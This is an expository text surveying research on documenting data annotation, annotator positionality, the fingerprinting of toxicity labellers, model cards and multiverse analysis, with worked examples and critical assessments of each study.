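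Miceli and colleagues think regulation could push companies towards documentation, but they warn that a rule aimed only at producing documents may become "merely an administrative exercise towards compliance". They prefer rules that encourage a reflexive state of mind, though an inspector would find that much harder to check than a document.

The researchers call the study exploratory and limit its findings to the companies and people they met. The 2019 observations had a different purpose, to study work practices in general. The researchers also chose impact-sourcing companies partly because these responded most openly to a request for access, and companies that turn researchers away may behave differently. The study does show that a client's category can pass into a dataset without a recorded reason, because one clear case is enough to show this. As of 2021, nobody had tried the proposed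 remedy, a reflexive record, so it was not known whether one would have changed the five categories.

### What annotators wanted to know

For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues followed the same two companies for two and a half years. They drew on 33 interviews, gave managers repeated feedback, and in late 2021 ran five workshops in which workers and managers redesigned the companies' documentation.

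After analysing their 2019 fieldwork, the researchers told the Buenos Aires company that its focus on measuring individuals clashed with its stated aim of helping workers to develop. Nati, by then in charge of documentation, asked colleagues what they needed and built a wiki for each project, covering its tools, procedures and best practices. Outside criticism had changed what the company recorded, but the wikis soon began to serve the clients. One requester edited the wikis and circulated them within its own company, and the largest client kept adding requirements, while the labelling teams did most of the writing. A team leader, Sole, asked herself, "who am I doing this for?" At the workshops, several workers complained that they could not open the wikis, which managers restricted at clients' request. Others had not realised that they were allowed to read about other projects.

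By November 2021, the Sofia company was passing 90% of its projects to workers in Syria recruited by a partner organisation. Its managers had designed three forms, all in English, for managers to complete. One workshop brought the Syrian annotators together with three researchers from a Nordic university who were building a system to raise the alarm when someone falls into a harbour. The researchers played the part of annotators and said they would need to know the label types, the difficult cases and the precision required. The real annotators also wanted to know how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or those who had to look at it.

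The clients had sincerely tried to see the job from the annotators' side and had not thought of wages. That omission is a better argument for writing the record together than any appeal to principle. Pay also affects how annotators work. The company divided each client's fee equally among the team, regardless of what each member had done, and the annotators had no say in how many people would share it. If the client wanted very exact outlines, they worked more hours for the same fee.

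Workers at both companies wanted the record to include the client's identity, the source of the data, the product the data would train, and every change to the instructions. The Syrian annotators also suggested a difficulty rating for each project and a written promise that clients would not put sensitive data to harmful uses. They had reason to ask. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones.

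The companies' management influenced which workers took part. In Buenos Aires, managers repeatedly declined to invite a client, and they turned down a session without managers, citing scheduling. The Syrian annotators did meet without managers, and their conversation moved from documentation to earning a living wage. The Buenos Aires workers asked mostly for clearer expectations and better navigation. Their fixed salaries may explain the difference, but so may the presence of their managers. The workshops gathered workers' wishes but did not test whether annotators who know a project's purpose and pay produce better labels.

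### Records that name the worker

Fuller records can also make it easier to monitor the people who label the data. In the 2021 study, Nati explained that someone outside the team checked its work and recorded the percentage of right and wrong answers. The company recorded who had made an error even when the team corrected it before the client noticed. In 2019 the quality department turned such figures into a "scoreboard" that the whole company could see. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) likewise found that monitoring and tracking were central at two data centres. The Syrian annotators shared accounts because of limits in their software, and tracked how many annotations each had done in a spreadsheet that any of them could read or alter.

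These records can identify the worker who assigned a wrong label, but none that Miceli and colleagues describe identifies the person at the client's company who decided to use five ethnicity categories, or seven.

Reflexive entries could add to the problem. An annotator who writes that she hesitated between two labels, or that an instruction made no sense, gives her manager material for her next performance review. If one annotator suffers for an honest entry, her colleagues will stop writing honest ones. As a compromise on pay, the Syrian annotators proposed that the documentation state a project's purpose and what it pays but keep individual earnings private. A company could treat doubts similarly, recording the disputed image, the competing labels and the person who decided, but not the annotator's name. This would not suit a researcher studying whether annotators' backgrounds affect their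 labels, because she has to connect the labels to people.

### A dataset whose contributors could change the form

Some projects have no chain of client, manager and annotator. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) held multilingual workshops with journalists and activists to annotate news stories about gender-related violence. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes World Wide Dishes, a collection of texts and images about food that volunteers built through a web form. By the end of April 2024 it contained 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. "Community ambassadors" recruited contributors in their home regions and reported their complaints to the organisers, who were all ambassadors too.

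The organisers discussed this feedback in a shared document while they were building the dataset. Several decisions changed as a result:

- They added questions about matters such as utensils and the time of day a dish is eaten, which they would not have known to ask.
- Ambassadors reported that contributors could read the consent form in their own languages but could not understand it, so the organisers put a short version in front of the text that the university had approved.
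- They had planned to use mailing lists and social media, and moved to WhatsApp because contributors asked for it.
- An ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major ethnic groups, were under-represented, and found someone from that community to spread the word.

They also avoided the problem with the five "ethnicities" by letting contributors describe a region or cultural group in their own words and attach a dish to several countries. The organisers did not rule on which version was authentic. An earlier dataset had assigned a single "pottage" to eight African countries, although each has its own.

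Between August and October 2024, nine organisers wrote or recorded reflections on the project, which Hall and colleagues then analysed. Most of the authors were therefore studying their own work, months after the event, and they acknowledge that they concentrated on what had weighed on them. The form did change, but it is less clear whether keeping notes helped to change it, because the people who spotted a bad question also had the authority to replace it. Eva, who spotted one in Sofia, had no such authority. A team with the same authority but no shared document might have done just as well.

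The organisers also recorded the project's problems. They had no money to pay contributors, and some ambassadors hesitated to ask friends and relatives to work for nothing. They worried that African contributors in particular might be volunteering out of fear of exclusion. They had to delete pictures without a clear licence, and the collection was left with 372 images for its 765 dishes. The project's leaderboard showed that one contributor had supplied all 33 dishes then listed for the Philippines and four had supplied Algeria's 85. A user who sees only the figure of 106 countries might assume that one contributor's dishes represent a whole country's cooking.

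To protect contributors, the organisers published the dishes without personal details and stored names, ages and nationalities separately. They published a contributor's name only with that person's consent. Contributors who wanted to remain anonymous still had to give their age, because the ethics review required proof that they were adults.

### Asking annotators where they stand

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked annotators to record their positionality each time they made a judgement. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies, and later interviewed five of them. Participants first stated their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted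 the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with a part of their identity, and explained the connection.

The explanations preserved differences that an average rating would hide. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman took the same words to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. Another Black woman objected that the advertisement treated darker skin as inferior, although in the job advertisement she had noticed gender. A fixed list of each annotator's characteristics would not have shown which characteristics mattered in her response to each advertisement.

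Some participants also reconsidered their judgements. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Writing seems to have changed this participant's judgement, which is what reflexive documentation is meant to do. But Arzberger and colleagues do not say how many participants changed their minds, and they had no comparison group that only reread the text. They had also filled both texts with cues about gender, and their central question, "How did my social identity shape this perception?", presupposes that it did.

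The exercise took 32 minutes on average. At £9 an hour, two labelled texts cost about £4.80. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving it for difficult or high-stakes judgements. Some participants found it painful. One man became emotional when he remembered his childhood, and a white woman felt awkward and guilty about her advantages. Others revealed very little, and one man's entire comment was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to hold back, although people in a hurry could have given the same answers.

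They also report some performative engagement, which is hard to avoid when a requester pays for reflection and can reject unsatisfactory work. The tags could mislead too. One woman criticised the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender", so software that read only the tags would misreport her objection. The annotators examined themselves at length but had no part in choosing the definition of fairness, which the requesters took from a dictionary.

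Personal details can also identify an unnamed person. Arzberger and colleagues warn that separate facts may do this in combination, but in their own sample one fact could be enough, because only one of the 30 participants gave their ethnicity as Asian. Anyone who knew that an Asian acquaintance had taken part could pick out that person's answers, including any memories of discrimination. A requester could publish the explanations without their writers' ethnicity, gender and ability, but readers would then lose much of what Arzberger and colleagues set out to record.

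## A toxic-comment classifier: comparing the researcher, the labellers and the model

Arzberger and colleagues paid annotators about £2.40 for each judgement they explained. At that price, explanations for the 1.6 million ratings in one well-known collection of Wikipedia comments would cost nearly £4 million. Cambo and Gergle tried a cheaper approach on this collection. They inferred annotators' standpoints from their ratings, then positioned a researcher and several trained models relative to the annotators.

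The collection grew out of a project by Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon that combined crowd workers and machine learning to measure personal attacks on Wikipedia (*Ex Machina*, 2016). The comments come from the talk pages where editors discuss articles. Annotators saw each comment without the conversation around it and rated it from −2 (very toxic) to +2 (very healthy). The instructions defined toxicity by how likely a comment was to make the reader leave the discussion. In all, 3,591 annotators rated 159,686 comments, and each comment got about ten ratings.

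### Ten ratings reduced to one label

A researcher building a toxic-comment classifier faces much the same choices as the historian with her newspapers, and must also decide how long to search for better settings. Cambo and Gergle pay particular attention to the step between rating and training, when the researcher checks whether annotators agree and combines their ratings.

When many annotators have each rated only some of the items, researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. For the Wikipedia ratings, alpha is 0.45. Klaus Krippendorff describes 0.8 as the customary minimum and 0.667 as the lowest limit for even tentative conclusions. By that standard a researcher should reject the ratings, yet many have trained classifiers on them, and the Google company Jigsaw used them for Perspective, a service that scores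 comments for websites. Vague instructions, careless work and real differences of opinion all lower alpha, so a researcher can't tell from alpha alone why the annotators disagreed.

The researcher then gives each comment a single label. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) counts a comment as abusive if more than half of its annotators found it toxic, which applies to 15,362 comments, or 9.6%. Cambo and Gergle describe another common rule, which takes the most frequent rating. The two rules can give opposite results. If four annotators answer "neither", three "toxic" and three "very toxic", the most frequent rating is "neither", although six of the ten found the comment toxic. Either rule discards the dissenting ratings before training starts. An average of 5.57 men and 2.97 women rated each comment, so when the sexes disagree, the label will usually match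 the men's view.

### Model positionality and computational reflexivity

Cambo and Gergle argue that a classifier trained on such labels has its own social and cultural position in relation to the people who build it, label its data and depend on its decisions. They call this model positionality. They note that Facebook disclosed that its filters agreed with only 38% of the harassment reports from users and moderators. Such a gap, they argue, need not be a technical fault, because people disagree about what harassment is and a model applies only one view of it.

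A list of the researcher's decisions does not make that view easy to see. Cambo and Gergle therefore propose computational reflexivity, a set of computational methods and ways of thinking that support reflexivity in data science. They want it to supplement journals and discussion, because a researcher who looks only at herself will miss the influence of thousands of annotators and the algorithm. Bourdieu also thought introspection was not enough.

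### Building a fingerprint

The obvious way to compare two annotators is to look at the comments they both rated. In this collection they would have almost none. An average annotator rated about 445 comments, and two people who each drew 445 at random from 159,686 would share about one. Cambo and Gergle get round this with annotator fingerprinting, which compares how people rate similar comments:

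1. An algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation finds topics, meaning sets of words that tend to occur together, and works out how much of each topic a comment contains. Cambo and Gergle tried between 2 and 20 topics and chose 13, the number with the best perplexity, a measure of how well a topic model predicts the words in a text.
2. For each annotator, they group the comments by the rating that person gave and combine the topic figures within each group. This produces a matrix with 13 rows for topics and five columns for ratings.
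3. They flatten the matrix by writing its rows one after another, as a vector of 65 numbers.
4. They compare two annotators' vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors' direction and not on their length:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each label four comments on each of two topics, insults and wars, as toxic or not toxic. Ana labels three of the insults toxic but only one of the comments on wars, so her vector is (3, 1, 1, 3). Ben labels three comments toxic on both topics, so his is (3, 1, 3, 1). Their similarity is (9 + 1 + 3 + 3) / (√20 × √20) = 16/20 = 0.8.

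That score means something only in comparison with other annotators' scores. The entries are never negative, so the similarity can't be either, and two people who disagree about wars can still get a score that sounds high. Even a third annotator who reversed all of Ana's proportions, with (1, 3, 3, 1), would score 12/20 = 0.6 with her.

### Looking for shared positions

Position mining searches the fingerprints for groups of annotators who rate similar comments alike. Cambo and Gergle first used UMAP, a method designed to compress long vectors into fewer dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. They then applied DBSCAN, which forms clusters wherever many points lie close together and leaves isolated points unassigned. DBSCAN does not require the researcher to set the number of clusters in advance.

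They judged the clusters by the silhouette score, which for each annotator is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of the annotator's own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The average score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. It was 0.29 without UMAP and 0.37 with it. Two main clusters emerged, of 1,730 and 900 people, which leaves 961 annotators, over a quarter, outside both.

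When Cambo and Gergle grouped the annotators by demographic traits instead, every silhouette score was below 0.02. This comparison favours their method, because DBSCAN searches for dense groups and leaves out people who fit nowhere, while groups such as "women" or "people over 45" are not chosen to produce a good silhouette score. The low scores show that people who shared a trait did not rate comments in a distinctive way, but they don't show that the two clusters are real schools of opinion.

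Later work gives reason to treat the 0.37 score with caution. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) trained models to predict how each of 784 annotators would judge bias in news sentences, then clustered the models' internal representations. They cite 0.5 as the threshold for moderately good clusters. One of their models scored 0.02 without compression and 0.47 with UMAP, so the score can depend heavily on the choice of compression.

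For Vitsakis and colleagues' best model, UMAP and an older method, principal component analysis, gave almost the same silhouette score, a measure of how well separated clusters are (0.53 and 0.54). But 36.8% of the UMAP clusters had a political make-up clearly different from the whole dataset's, compared with 15% of the principal component analysis clusters. When the researchers read through clusters made with the older method, they found that most had formed around annotators' identification codes or similar sentences, so people in a well-separated cluster did not necessarily share an outlook.

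### Decorum, or the use of a scale?

To find out how their two clusters differed, Cambo and Gergle counted words from 210 categories in the comments that each annotator had rated toxic. They then compared the clusters using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Negative emotion had the highest D, at 0.188, and ridicule, swearing and aggression were also in the top 25.

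Cambo and Gergle suggest that labellers in the larger cluster care more about decorum, while those in the smaller one accept crude language from editors who are trying to improve an article. In one comment, an editor told another to shut up and called them a racist for judging acupuncture by Western science alone. Labellers in the larger cluster rated the comment −2, and those in the smaller one rated it +1.

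Other categories on the list fit this explanation less well. Children (0.179) and business (0.177) separated the clusters slightly more than swearing did (0.171), and toys and driving were also in the top 25. An annotator who rates more comments as toxic will have higher counts in every category. The clusters may therefore differ mainly in how many comments their members rated, or in how readily they used the toxic end of the scale. A simple check would be to divide each annotator's counts by the total number of words in the comments they rated toxic.

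The fingerprint makes this worry more serious because cosine similarity treats "very toxic" and "toxic" as no more alike than "very toxic" and "very healthy". Two people with the same opinions can therefore look very different if one of them avoids extreme ratings. Cambo and Gergle acknowledge that ignoring the order of the ratings is somewhat naive. The disagreement over the acupuncture comment is harder to explain this way, since the clusters' ratings fall on opposite sides of neutral. Cambo and Gergle present that comment as typical.

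### The researcher rates 97 comments

Cambo then rated comments himself to see how his judgements compared with those of the labellers. He took 13 comments from each level of disagreement between the clusters, because a random sample would have contained mostly bland ones. One level had fewer than 13, so he rated 97 in total. He made notes as he rated them.

Many of Cambo's difficulties came from missing context. In one comment, an editor accused another of breaking Wikipedia's rules on civility, and Cambo could not judge the accusation without seeing what the other editor had written. A second comment complained that the CIA kept deleting links, which annotators might consider a healthy warning or a toxic smear depending on whether they found it plausible. A third, on "free people of color" in colonial Virginia, required historical knowledge that he lacked.

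The researcher had expected to learn how to improve the model, but he found that many of his ratings had no obvious connection to the values he would have said he held beforehand. This is the study's best evidence that the exercise can change a researcher's mind, though it comes from one person trying out his own method. He reached this finding by reading comments and taking notes, which any researcher could do in an afternoon without computing a fingerprint.

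In Cambo and Gergle's study, the fingerprint surprised the researcher once. He prefers online communities where people feel welcome and safe, so he expected to be in the middle of the larger cluster, but he was near its border with the smaller one. He then remembered comments in which an editor repeated someone else's swearing to complain about it, and realised how hard they were to rate.

His sample may also explain where his fingerprint fell relative to the crowd workers'. They rated comments drawn at random, while he rated a selection with many contentious ones, and a fingerprint depends on both which comments a person sees and how they rate them. To rule this out, he could have rated a random sample too, or rebuilt the crowd workers' fingerprints from comments as divisive as his.

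### Where the models landed

A model can have a fingerprint too, since it also assigns labels to comments. Cambo and Gergle trained logistic regression models on word counts, each using labels from the larger cluster, the smaller cluster or all annotators. They then placed the models on a two-dimensional map with the people. Models trained on one cluster's labels mostly landed near that cluster.

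As Cambo and Gergle increased a setting called C, the models trained on everyone's labels varied widely in which cluster they resembled and how closely. A small C keeps the weight of each word close to zero, while a large C lets the model weight a word heavily because of a few training comments. Researchers normally choose C by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error. This choice, which looks purely technical, thus affected whose judgements the model reproduced, even though the training data stayed the same.

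Models with small values of C best predicted the most frequent rating, so a researcher following the usual procedure would have picked one of them. On the map, these models were in an area with very few annotators. Cambo suspects that combining the ratings creates a perspective that hardly anyone holds, much as the average of two distant groups can fall in the empty space between them.

He warns against reading too much into a two-dimensional map of such long vectors, because UMAP involves chance and can distort distances. The enlarged map of these models also includes his own fingerprint, so at least one human may have been close to them. A firmer test would count how many annotators are close to each model when all 65 numbers are compared.

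### What the researcher would write down

Cambo and Gergle suggest recording such findings in a model card or a positionality statement. For a researcher who repeated their study and had to choose a model for a real website, the entries might look like this invented example:

- **Labels:** "I used the most frequent of ten ratings. Alpha was 0.45. I will also train on the more-than-half rule, and if the two models disagree on more than one comment in twenty, I will report both."
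- **Model:** "The value of C with the lowest error put the model between the two clusters. I chose a larger value that moved it towards the cluster that objects to swearing, because the site's moderators asked for civility. The users had no say."
- **My own position:** "I rated 97 comments before choosing. I prefer polite forums, and I could not judge complaints about other editors without seeing the thread. If we collect new ratings, annotators should see the two previous comments."
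- **Annotators left out:** "More than a quarter of the annotators are in neither cluster. I have not looked at what they object to."

The entry on the researcher's position could do the most good because it leads to a better rating task. Cambo and Gergle's case study ends with questions for an organisation to discuss, such as whether it values civility above article quality, rather than with a revised task or classifier.

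The method also gives the researcher new power over annotators. If one cluster consistently rated African-American English as toxic, Cambo and Gergle would consider giving its labels less weight or ignoring them, and would document that decision. Vitsakis and colleagues point out that someone could just as easily find a marginalised group's labels and remove them to improve a model's score. A written reason at least lets an outsider tell these cases apart. Cambo and Gergle also warn that researchers could use the method's added complexity to hide disappointing results.

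### Groups by trait or by behaviour

The case for grouping people by their ratings rests partly on *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of the same Wikipedia data. Agreement (alpha) was 0.468 among women and 0.494 among men, so neither group had a common view that a model could represent. Classifiers trained only on women's ratings detected 43% of the comments that women considered toxic, but 47% of those that men considered toxic. Balancing the annotators by sex would therefore not guarantee a model that serves both equally well. Binns and colleagues suggested that clustering users by behaviour might reveal groups with conflicting views of offence, and Cambo and Gergle later clustered annotators in this way.

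*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) likewise notes that the link between social groups and ratings is contested. It cites research that found LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic, and other research that found no significant difference between the sexes on four tasks.

Demographic groups still have the advantage that readers know who is in them. *NLPositionality* (2023) averages the ratings within each group and correlates the averages with a dataset's labels or a model's predictions. For "Telling a woman what to do", women's average rating was −1.33 and men's was −0.38, a difference that anyone can understand and act on. Non-binary annotators averaged −0.33, but their variance was 4.33, compared with 0.27 for women, so the average describes hardly any of them. A fingerprint would distinguish these annotators from one another, but the researcher could not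 learn from it that they were non-binary.

### Later tests of the idea

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They used cosine similarity to place four small language models among human annotators, then checked which demographic groups were nearby. They summarised each annotator in three numbers, based on how badly that person's ratings fitted the model's predictions, so annotators again did not need to have rated the same comments. They represented the model using only the comments to which it gave a label that no human had chosen.

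If a model were equally close to every group, about 25% of each group would be in the nearest quarter of annotators. When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from three other datasets, that quarter included 21–22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28–29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group in the sample, so a shortage of annotators from that group does not explain their distance from the models.

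Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the text used to train all four models. But the figures barely changed between models or datasets, which could also mean that three numbers reflect the annotators' habits more than the models'. With profiles built from the annotators' own dataset, the figure for the same young men ranged from 13% to 27% across models.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether clusters of annotators are useful for training. They worked with 40 datasets in 18 languages and grouped annotators by their agreement on shared texts. Fifteen of the datasets had enough annotators to form clusters. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, a model trained on majority labels had an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 23.5 out of 100, and the best model trained on clusters scored 71.8.

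The gains varied, and in some languages a simple vote among cluster models did worse than majority labels. Belay and colleagues also chose the number of clusters themselves, usually three. Their results are good evidence that keeping disagreement in the training data can help a model predict the majority's labels. Because they scored every model against those labels, the results don't show whether keeping disagreement also helps a model represent the minority.

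Arzberger and colleagues name fingerprinting and position mining among the methods that leave annotators passive, since someone else infers their standpoint from their behaviour. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) adds that research on disagreement assumes the labels already contain whatever an annotator's position contributes. It proposes a stage before labelling that draws out annotators' relevant experience. This objection matters for fingerprints because if annotators guess what the requester wants, as the team in Buenos Aires did with its petrol-station video, their fingerprints reflect that guess. Cambo and Gergle inferred a taste for decorum from word counts and a few comments. A researcher who can still reach the annotators could show members of each cluster the acupuncture comment and ask why they rated it as they did.

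## Model cards and the record of why a model was chosen

Cambo and Gergle suggested recording what they had learned about their toxic-comment classifiers in a model card, a one- or two-page document that developers publish with a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, including Gebru, the first author of the datasheets paper, designed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They objected that the public learned of a model's systematic errors only after release, from the people affected. Joy Buolamwini, for example, discovered that commercial software could not detect her face, and later helped show that such systems make disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

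### The nine sections

| Section | What developers report | What they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type, training method and licence | Nothing |
| Intended use | Intended tasks and users, and uses to avoid | Why they built the model |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and conditions that may affect performance | Why they report results for some factors and not others |
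| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds and uncertainty | Why they chose these measures and thresholds |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and how they prepared them | Why they chose these datasets |
| Training data | The same details, as far as they can disclose them | The same reasons, if possible |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Nothing |
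| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps taken to reduce them | Which ethical concerns they weighed during development |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups, further tests and advice | Nothing |

Developers thus have to justify how they measured the model, but not why they chose it. Under model details, they can write "logistic regression" without giving a reason. The historian who counts protests could complete all nine sections of the model card without mentioning the large language model that found five more protest reports in her validation set.

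### Errors by group and by kind

An average over the whole test set can hide a model's failures for some groups. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for results by group, which they call unitary, and by combinations of groups, which they call intersectional. They illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges replied that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But it hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for the factory jobs.

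A test can mislead in the same way. Suppose a smile detector is wrong about 5 of 100 young men, 15 of 100 young women, 15 of 100 older men and 5 of 100 older women. Its error rate is 10% for men, women, young people and older people. Only a breakdown by both age and gender shows that the detector is wrong three times as often for young women and older men as for everyone else.

Mistakes also differ in kind, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates. The historian's classifier wrongly flagged 30 articles and missed 20 protest reports, so its rates are:

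- False positive rate: 30 of the 900 other articles, or 3.3%.
- False negative rate: 20 of the 100 protest reports, or 20%.
- False discovery rate: 30 of the 110 flags, or 27%.
- False omission rate: 20 of the 890 articles without a flag, or 2.2%.

People may disagree about which error rate matters most. The operators of a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people it watches may want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to explain which rates they prioritized and why.

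### A card for a smile detector

One of the paper's two example cards describes a neural network that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Its developers, at Google and the University of Toronto, trained a face-recognition network further on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They tested it by age and gender, which annotators had judged from appearance. At a decision threshold of 0.5, all four error rates are between 4% and 14%.

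The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so when the network labels an older man as smiling, the label is much more likely to be wrong. The false negative rate is higher for men as a whole, so the network misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that further training on photographs of older men might even out the errors.

In the card, the developers acknowledge a limit to the model's construct validity. CelebA's annotators judged how a face looked, so the developers rule out using the network to detect emotion. They also note that they could not compare results by race or skin type.

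The developers recommend the detector particularly for younger audiences. This fits the results, but a reader can't tell whether they had young users in mind from the start or settled on them after seeing the errors for older men. If they settled on them afterwards, the stated purpose would be a workaround for those errors, which a later developer would want to know. The card gives no reason for starting from a face-recognition network, and its only reason for using CelebA is that it served as "a basic proof-of-concept".

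The other card comes closer to recording a rejected model. It covers the toxicity classifier behind Perspective, and Mitchell and colleagues compare versions 1 and 5 on artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated the terms more equally. The card therefore gives at least one reason for replacing version 1, although the team described its remedies elsewhere.

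Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. They doubt that standardisation will soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards.

### What the template lacks

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared the original model card template with 43 requirements they drew from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation templates, three studies of model cards and ten actual cards. The template covers 20 of these requirements. It has no entry for how a model explains its predictions, how users can overrule it, where the training data came from, or what trade-offs the developers made between competing aims such as accuracy and fairness.

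Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish a datasheet alongside the card and listed methods for explaining predictions as optional. The missing trade-offs matter more, because explaining a trade-off, such as giving up some accuracy for a simpler model, also explains why the developer chose that model. Puhlfürß and colleagues found no trade-offs in any of the ten cards. They had not selected the cards for poor quality: earlier studies had praised five of them, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

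Puhlfürß and colleagues want a more detailed template. But developers often leave sections of the current one empty, and adding more could make that worse unless they have help from software such as the DocML tool from *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). A card could also meet all 43 requirements without naming any model the developers rejected.

### Stating an expectation first

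Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, describe model cards as a record of finished models and offer a method for the period before that. The two computer scientists, at Aarhus University in Denmark, have developers answer eight questions while they design a model:

1. What is the model meant to achieve?
2. What are good examples of the desired behaviour?
3. Which features of the examples are relevant, and which are not?
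4. What types of pattern should the model use, and how complex are they?
5. How will the developers compare competing models?
6. How will the algorithm search for the best one?
7. How should the model present its output?
8. How will the developers evaluate it in its actual context of use?

Together, the answers form a "pre hoc" explanation, a description of how the model should behave and why, written before anyone has seen it behave. Enni and Assent compare this to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan for an experiment before running it. If the finished model doesn't behave as described, the developers can look for a mistake in the code. If they find none, one of their assumptions was probably wrong.

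Enni and Assent work through an invented project modelled on AlexNet, a well-known network for recognising objects in pictures. The developers want to sort photographs from social media. They choose a convolutional network, whose layers combine patterns of neighbouring pixels into larger patterns, because they expect objects to consist of such patterns. Experiments showed that networks of this type were biased towards texture, although researchers had assumed that they learn increasingly complex shapes. A good test score would not have revealed this bias. A team that had written "shapes" in answer to the fourth question would know which of its assumptions had failed.

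The historian could write down beforehand that "strike", "march" and "police" should get the largest weights. If the largest weight belongs to a garbled fragment found only in one newspaper's scans, the model has partly learned to recognise a newspaper that reported many protests. It may then do badly on a thirteenth paper, even if it scores well on the first twelve.

Enni and Assent encourage developers to refine their answers as they go but do not ask them to keep dated versions, so a team could rewrite its expectation to match the result. They also report no trial with developers. Their fifth question concerns how an algorithm ranks different versions of one model, so developers can answer it without naming the other types of model they considered. Enni and Assent do recommend noting when a shortage of computing power determined the choice, so that a team with more computing power can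 reconsider it.

### Trying every defensible combination

Researchers can also record the alternatives by running them. Steegen et al. (2016) named this approach in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Suppose the historian asks whether protests became more frequent between 1905 and 1910. She can defend three rules for cleaning the scans (keep every page, correct the text by software, or drop garbled pages), four algorithms, and two metrics for setting the threshold:

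3 × 4 × 2 = 24 analyses

She runs and reports all 24. Suppose protests increase in 16 of them, but not in the eight where she dropped garbled pages (1 × 4 × 2 = 8). The answer then depends on the cleaning rule, not the algorithm or the metric. If most garbled pages come from the later years, dropping them has removed the protests she was trying to count.

Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on a study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013), which found that single women were less religious when fertile and women in relationships were more religious. For the first of the study's two experiments, with 275 women, Steegen et al. listed five ways to define high and low fertility, two ways to estimate a woman's next period, three ways to classify relationships, three rules for irregular cycles, and two rules for women unsure of their dates. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They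 kept 120 and removed 60 as inconsistent, such as those that estimated the next period from a woman's reported cycle length but excluded women based on calculated cycle length.

The original result had a p-value of 0.012, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about once in 80 experiments if there were no effect. Psychologists usually accept p-values below 0.05. Only seven of the 120 analyses met that standard, and about six would be expected to if fertility had no effect. (The analyses use data from the same women, so they are not independent tests.) In the second experiment, with 502 women, 88 of 210 analyses met it, a result Steegen et al. consider too ambiguous for a firm conclusion.

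Listing the alternatives also revealed a badly worded question. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which might mean single or committed. A clearer answer option, which researchers could use in their next study, would reduce the 120 combinations to 40.

Preregistration would not have revealed the problem, because it fixes one combination in advance and leaves the other 119 unexamined. Similarly, a pre hoc explanation makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but it can't show whether a different choice would have changed the result.

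A multiverse analysis still depends on researchers' judgment about which options are reasonable. Steegen et al. took their options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators where possible, and admit that the list is subjective. They varied only the data processing, and mention varying the statistical model as a possible extension.

The method doesn't supply reasons either. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical rationale. If the 24 analyses give conflicting results, the historian still has to argue for one cleaning rule or admit that she doesn't know.

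### How computer scientists pick a language model

The reason for choosing a model may be ordinary. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, the public rankings of language models by test scores or users' votes. The interviewees were five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and through participants' contacts.

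Seven participants chose models mainly on the advice of peers, and one of them estimated that such advice accounted for 90% of choices. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. One researcher picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular among colleagues in the lab. Participants also tended to reuse a satisfactory model for their next project without looking for a better one.

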